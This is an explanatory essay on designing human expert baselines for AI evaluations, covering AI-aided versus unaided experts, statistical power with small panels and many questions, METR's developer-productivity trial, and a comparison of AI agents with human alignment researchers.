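It is harder to predict how refusals would affect a baseline of unaided ability. The baseline would be too high if the people who decline have lost practice by relying on AI, but too low if the most skilled people were the first to adopt AI and so are the ones who decline. Researchers should therefore report how many qualified people declined and why, and ask participants how often they normally use AI.

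METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but they could still refuse to join. METR could also have each programmer use AI for all tasks or none, but it expects that even more people would then refuse to take part.

### Should experts still work unaided?

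If experts normally work with AI, an unaided baseline may describe a situation that rarely occurs. A company deciding whether to replace a programmer with an AI system needs to compare the system with a programmer who uses today's tools. Forbidding those tools can also make experts look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, rather than by writing code, and suggest letting future participants use their usual tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes more generally that human baselines can be too low unless people have enough time, suitable tools and good incentives.

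In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build AI agents, two people attempted each task with help from Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The researchers excluded anyone who had written the tasks. The AI system did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks. This suggests that a person with an AI assistant could still do better than the system alone, although two people per task is a very small sample.

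The case for unaided work is strongest when people are checking AI. If experts use a language model to write an answer key, the key may contain the model's mistakes, and a similar model will then get credit for repeating them. Aided baselines also become outdated whenever a better model appears.

An aided score can also hide how little the person contributed. Suppose experts score 65 percent alone, a model scores 90 percent alone, and experts using the model score 91 percent (invented figures). If the researchers report only the 91 percent, a new model that also scores 91 percent will appear to match human experts when it has mostly matched the older model.

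A study can also forbid AI for only the skill being measured. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compared people and AI at planning research. The experts had to design experiments and interpret the results without AI, but an AI programmer wrote and ran their code. The AI systems under test worked with the same AI programmer, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the comparison. The best system, Opus 5.5, reached the comparison score with less than half the computing time that the best expert attempts needed, though the margin of error was wide.

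For most oversight experiments, unaided judgment is still the right starting point, because researchers need to know what people can notice without relying on the kind of system they are checking. But if future overseers will have AI tools, researchers shouldn't test only unaided judgment. If the budget allows, they could randomly assign experts to work with or without AI, and also test the AI alone. They should recruit only people who would accept either assignment, and pay enough that those who prefer to use AI still agree to take part.

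## How much can a small panel of experts show?

A study that randomly assigns experts to work with or without AI may have only a dozen experts, so its result depends partly on which experts the researchers happened to hire and which questions they wrote. Both the experts and the questions are samples, since researchers usually want to draw conclusions about experts and questions in general.

Psychologists have often treated the participants in an experiment as a sample, but not the materials. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), this was still the usual practice despite numerous warnings, and it can seriously bias results. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) suspect that it explains many failures to replicate published findings. They give formulas for 15 experimental designs, one of which suits small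 panels particularly well.

### Three sources of uncertainty

In what Judd and colleagues call a counterbalanced design, every expert answers half of the questions after reading a debate and half without one. The researchers vary which half, so that for any given question, half of the experts read a debate.

The measured benefit of debate is the average accuracy with it minus the average accuracy without it. An expert who is good at everything raises both averages equally, and so does an easy question, so neither changes the difference. Three other things do:

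- Debate helps some people more than others. If the benefit has a variance of a across people (variance is the square of the standard deviation), then the average benefit among p people has a variance of a/p.
- Debate helps more on some questions than on others. If the benefit has a variance of b across questions, then the average over k questions has a variance of b/k.
- Individual answers also vary for other reasons, such as lucky guesses. Call this residual variance s. With N answers in total, each condition has N/2 of them, so each average has a variance of s ÷ (N/2), or 2s/N. The variances of the two averages add up to 4s/N.

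The variance of the measured benefit is therefore

Var = a/p + b/k + 4s/N.

Judd and colleagues write the same formula in a different notation, in which a and b are each four times their corresponding variances.

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured benefit and the true one. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a given probability, called its power, which is usually set at 80 percent. At that power and a 5 percent significance level, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

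### Twelve experts or 300 crowdworkers?

Take the invented figures a = 0.01, b = 0.0225 and s = 0.2025. The benefit of debate then has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people and 15 across questions. The residual standard deviation is 45 points, which is realistic when every answer is either right or wrong.

Twelve experts who each answer 40 questions give 480 answers, so the variance is

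0.01/12 + 0.0225/40 + 4 × 0.2025/480 = 0.00083 + 0.00056 + 0.00169 = 0.00308.

The standard error is 5.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 16 points. Debate would have to raise accuracy from, say, 60 to 76 percent for this study to detect the improvement reliably.

If 300 crowdworkers each answer 10 of the same 40 questions, they give 3,000 answers, and the variance is

0.01/300 + 0.0225/40 + 4 × 0.2025/3,000 = 0.00003 + 0.00056 + 0.00027 = 0.00087.

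Having 25 times as many people only halves the minimum detectable effect, to about 8 points. Most of the remaining variance comes from the questions, and adding people doesn't reduce that part (0.00056). Even with unlimited crowdworkers, the study couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7 points.

| Design | Answers | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 experts, 40 questions | 480 | 16 points |
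| 12 experts, 40 questions, each expert in only one condition | 480 | 22 points |
| 24 experts, 40 questions | 960 | 12 points |
| 12 experts, 80 questions | 960 | 12 points |
| 12 experts, unlimited questions | Unlimited | 8 points |
| 300 crowdworkers, each answering 10 of 40 questions | 3,000 | 8 points |
| Unlimited crowdworkers, 40 questions | Unlimited | 7 points |
| 300 crowdworkers, each answering 10 of 300 questions | 3,000 | 5 points |

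To make the two pools easier to compare, the table uses the same variances for both and assumes that no one guesses without reading.

The limit is stricter when each question appears in only one condition, because the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. Judd and colleagues give a formula for this design, with examples such as judgments of people's faces. By their formula, if a study used eight faces and the differences between faces accounted for 30 percent of all variation, researchers would detect a medium-sized effect only about one time in five, however many people took part.

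Researchers who ignore that their questions are a sample get a standard error that is too small. In the crowdworker example, they would calculate 1.7 points instead of 2.9. If debate had no benefit on average across all such questions, they would still find a "significant" effect about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Their result would be valid for those 40 questions, but not for others like them.

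The 22-point figure in the table applies when each expert sees only one condition. Differences in general ability then don't cancel out, because the better experts may end up in the same group. If ability has a variance of c across experts, the first term of the formula grows from a/p to (a + 4c)/p. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points in ability, so c is 0.01. To get back to 16 points, the researchers would need 28 experts instead of 12.

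All these figures are slightly too optimistic for small panels. The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that researchers know the standard error exactly, but they have to estimate it, and 12 people give only a rough idea of how much experts differ. Judd and colleagues allow for this with the t-distribution, which sets a higher threshold for significance when the sample is small. For the 12 experts, this raises the multiplier to about 3.0 and the minimum detectable effect from 16 to 17 points. If each expert sees only one condition, the minimum detectable effect rises from 22 to about 25 points.

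### Getting more from the same experts

Using each expert as their own control is usually the cheapest improvement, since it needs no extra answers. It works best if researchers randomly assign each question, or small batch of questions, to be answered with or without a debate. If experts did all the debates on one day and all the unaided questions on another, tiredness on one of those days could look like an effect of debate.

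Adding questions can help as much as adding people. In the example, doubling the number of questions per expert reduces the minimum detectable effect to 12 points, just as doubling the number of experts does. It may be much easier to get another day's work from someone already on the panel than to find and vet another chemist.

Experts don't all need to answer the same questions. If the twelve experts still answered 40 questions each, but each question went to only two of them, one with a debate and one without, the same 480 answers would cover 240 questions. The minimum detectable effect would fall from 15.5 to 14.3 points with no extra work for the panel. Judd and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which 32 participants form eight groups of four and each group has its own four items. The drawback is that someone has to write the additional questions and answer keys, which may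 also require experts.

Researchers can also reduce the variance by choosing people or questions that are more alike, such as only organic chemists or only questions about reaction mechanisms. This makes an effect easier to detect but narrows the claim the study can support.

Researchers with a small panel may also be tempted to look for the individual experts who benefited most. *Partial pooling* makes this safer by moving each person's estimate towards the group average, especially when that person's data are noisy. Each expert in the example gives 20 answers in each condition, so chance adds a variance of about 0.020 to their measured benefit, twice the real variance of 0.010 between experts. Only about a third of the gap between an expert's measured benefit and the average is therefore likely to be real. If the average benefit is 10 points and one expert's measured benefit is 40, a better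 estimate for that expert is 20. Partial pooling does not make the group average more precise, and data from 12 people give only a rough estimate of how strongly to pool.

Researchers can also save money by checking the results partway through and stopping if they are already clear, but they need to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they test at the usual 5 percent level after half the data and again at the end, a method with no effect will appear to help or harm about 8 percent of the time. Requiring a p-value below 2.9 percent at both checks brings this back to 5 percent. Another common rule requires a p-value below about 0.5 percent halfway and 4.8 percent at the end, which makes early stopping rare but reduces power only slightly if the study continues. Both rules assume fairly large samples, so a halfway check with six experts needs extra caution.

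### Learning and carry-over

When the same people work under both conditions, the first can affect how they perform in the second. Practice is the simpler problem. Suppose debate adds 10 points to accuracy, and everyone does 6 points better in the second half of the study because they are used to the task. Experts who start with debate will appear to gain 4 points from it, and those who finish with it will appear to gain 16. If the two groups are the same size, the average gain is still the correct 10 points.

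Carry-over is harder to fix because it affects only one order. Suppose reading debates teaches experts to check quotations, so they keep 4 of the 10 points of benefit when they later work unaided. Experts who start with debate then show a benefit of 6 points, while the others still show 10. The average is 8, so the study underestimates the benefit of debate. The formula above does not cover this, since the models Judd and colleagues use assume no carry-over.

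Researchers can compare the two orders to look for carry-over, but with six experts in each order they would detect only a very large difference. They could instead use only the first half of the data, from before anyone switched. In the example, this would raise the minimum detectable effect from 16 to about 25 points. Preventing carry-over is better where possible, for instance by training everyone to check quotations before the study starts.

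Experts can carry over what they learned about a question, as well as skill, from one condition to another. An expert who has already answered a question with a debate can't answer it again unaided, so the counterbalanced design gives each person each question only once. Michael and colleagues went further and let each of their 19 participants judge only one question per story.

Some treatments can't be undone. For example, a novice who has learned from a chatbot how to grow cells can't unlearn it. Studies of such treatments need a separate group for each condition, and therefore more people.

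### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

A small panel can complete many tasks, as METR's first trial of AI and programming speed shows. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. As in METR's later study, the programmers listed their own tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Before the coin flip, they predicted how long the task would take with and without AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

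The programmers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent. Economists had forecast a reduction of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent. Even after the study, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, so asking them would have given the wrong answer.

If each programmer had worked only with AI or only without it, each group would have had about eight people, and one unusually slow worker could have changed the result. Randomising by task meant that the same people worked both with and without AI. Writing the task list first also prevented anyone from choosing easier or smaller tasks after learning whether AI was allowed.

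Becker and colleagues compared working times after adjusting for how long the programmer had expected each task to take without AI. These predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with actual times on tasks where AI was forbidden. If the correlation was about the same in the adjusted analysis, the predictions removed roughly a third of the variation, which is as useful as having about 50 percent more tasks. The adjustment also corrected for the coin flips having allowed AI on slightly harder tasks by chance. Without it, the slowdown would have appeared to be 34 percent instead of 19.

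Sixteen programmers are still a small sample of programmers, even if each does many tasks. If the effect of AI had a standard deviation of 20 points across people (an invented figure), the standard error with 16 people would be at least 5 points, however many tasks they did. Becker and colleagues had not recruited programmers at random and had assigned AI by task, so their default margins of error treat the 16 programmers as fixed, not as a random sample. The margins changed little when the researchers allowed for similarities between tasks by the same person, and were somewhat wider when they repeatedly drew random sets of programmers from the data, then random sets of each one's tasks.

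The programmers could choose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. They might have saved their most energetic hours for work without AI, though none reported doing so. To check for learning effects, the researchers also left out up to the first eight AI tasks each person completed, and the slowdown hardly changed.

Compliance was good but imperfect. The researchers found three cases of AI use in 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, and at least one was apparently accidental. Programmers also used no AI in about 16 percent of the recordings where it was allowed.

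The trial was much too small to reliably compare kinds of programmer, as the researchers warned. They initially found that AI sped up work by roughly 25 percent for people with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, but only one person was in that group. Another programmer later corrected their reported experience to more than 50 hours, and adding that person's tasks reduced the estimated speed-up to roughly zero.

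The trial also can't show what newer AI systems do, and METR's later study, which was weakened by refusals, didn't settle the question. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR called the new results "very weak evidence". The review also describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster.

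The first trial was expensive for its size. At $150 an hour and an average of two hours per task, the programmers' time alone would have cost about $74,000.

### Twenty-eight researchers against an AI

Experts can also provide a baseline for judging AI research ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to remove faults such as deception and flattery from small language models. For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of these faults. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults in the wider study. They could use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, but the ideas had to be their own.

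The researchers received $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, so the 30 ideas could have cost up to $36,000. Chen and colleagues carried out each idea, trained the model three times, and measured how far its scores moved from their starting point towards perfect. An idea that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

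The humans submitted each idea without seeing any results, while the AI agents tested their methods, read each other's findings and tried again for up to two days. The AI's result therefore does not show that it had better ideas than experienced researchers, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the AI's result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

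Only about four of the roughly 154 ideas per fault came from humans. If human and AI ideas had been equally good and equally varied, the best idea for a fault would have come from the AI about 97 percent of the time, and the AI would have won on all seven faults about 82 percent of the time. Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one.

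Noise makes the gap look larger too. Suppose chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 150 equally good methods, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Among four, it would be about 5 points too high, and less if the researchers averaged several training runs. They could remove this bias by retesting the winning methods and using only the new scores, or by comparing the human and AI winners on a test that neither side had used to choose its best method.

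The time the AI needed suggests that its early ideas weren't especially good. If the agents tested 150 methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 when they first beat the best human idea. This still supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AI can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match. An AI agent cost only about $4 an hour to run.

The panel may also have been weaker than the best available. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger incentives and more time and resources to develop better ideas. A baseline from 28 people with a few years' experience can't show whether the AI would beat those researchers.

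The same study tested whether human ideas help the AI. The agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But with two independent groups of 30, the study would have had 80 percent power only for a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large. Comparing runs on the same fault probably made the study more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest benefit from human guidance.

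### When the result is not significant, and when it is

If debate raises accuracy by 10 points, the study with twelve experts and 40 questions would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant effect. If it didn't find one, someone might wrongly report that debate doesn't help experts.

The range of plausible effects is more informative. If the measured benefit is 4 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about −8 to 16 points, so debate could be slightly harmful, useless or very helpful. The researchers could reasonably say that a benefit of 25 points is unlikely, which may be worth knowing if people had expected one that large.

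Showing that an effect is close to zero takes much more data than failing to detect one. Suppose researchers want to use the standard test to rule out any effect larger than 5 points in either direction. If the true effect is zero, a study with 40 questions would succeed only about a third of the time, even with unlimited participants, because the questions would still leave too much uncertainty.

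Significant results from small panels tend to overestimate the true effect. With a standard error of 5.6 points, the measured benefit must be at least 11 points to be significant. If the true benefit is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction is too high.

| True benefit | 12 experts: chance of a significant benefit | 12 experts: average significant estimate | 300 crowdworkers: chance of a significant benefit | 300 crowdworkers: average significant estimate |
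|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 14% | 14 points | 40% | 8 points |
| 10 points | 44% | 15 points | 92% | 10 points |
| 20 points | 95% | 21 points | Nearly 100% | 20 points |

These figures leave out the small-sample correction, which would make the experts' chances slightly lower. The exaggeration is worst when the true effect is small. If journals or companies publish only significant results, readers will see a 5-point benefit reported as 14 points. Stopping a study early because a planned interim analysis was significant exaggerates the estimate in the same way.

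A small panel is therefore best suited to testing for effects that would be large if they existed. When an effect looks large, researchers should repeat the study before relying on its size. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new materials as well as new people, and often more materials than the original study had. Twelve new experts answering the same 40 questions could reproduce a misleading result if debate happened to work unusually well on those questions.
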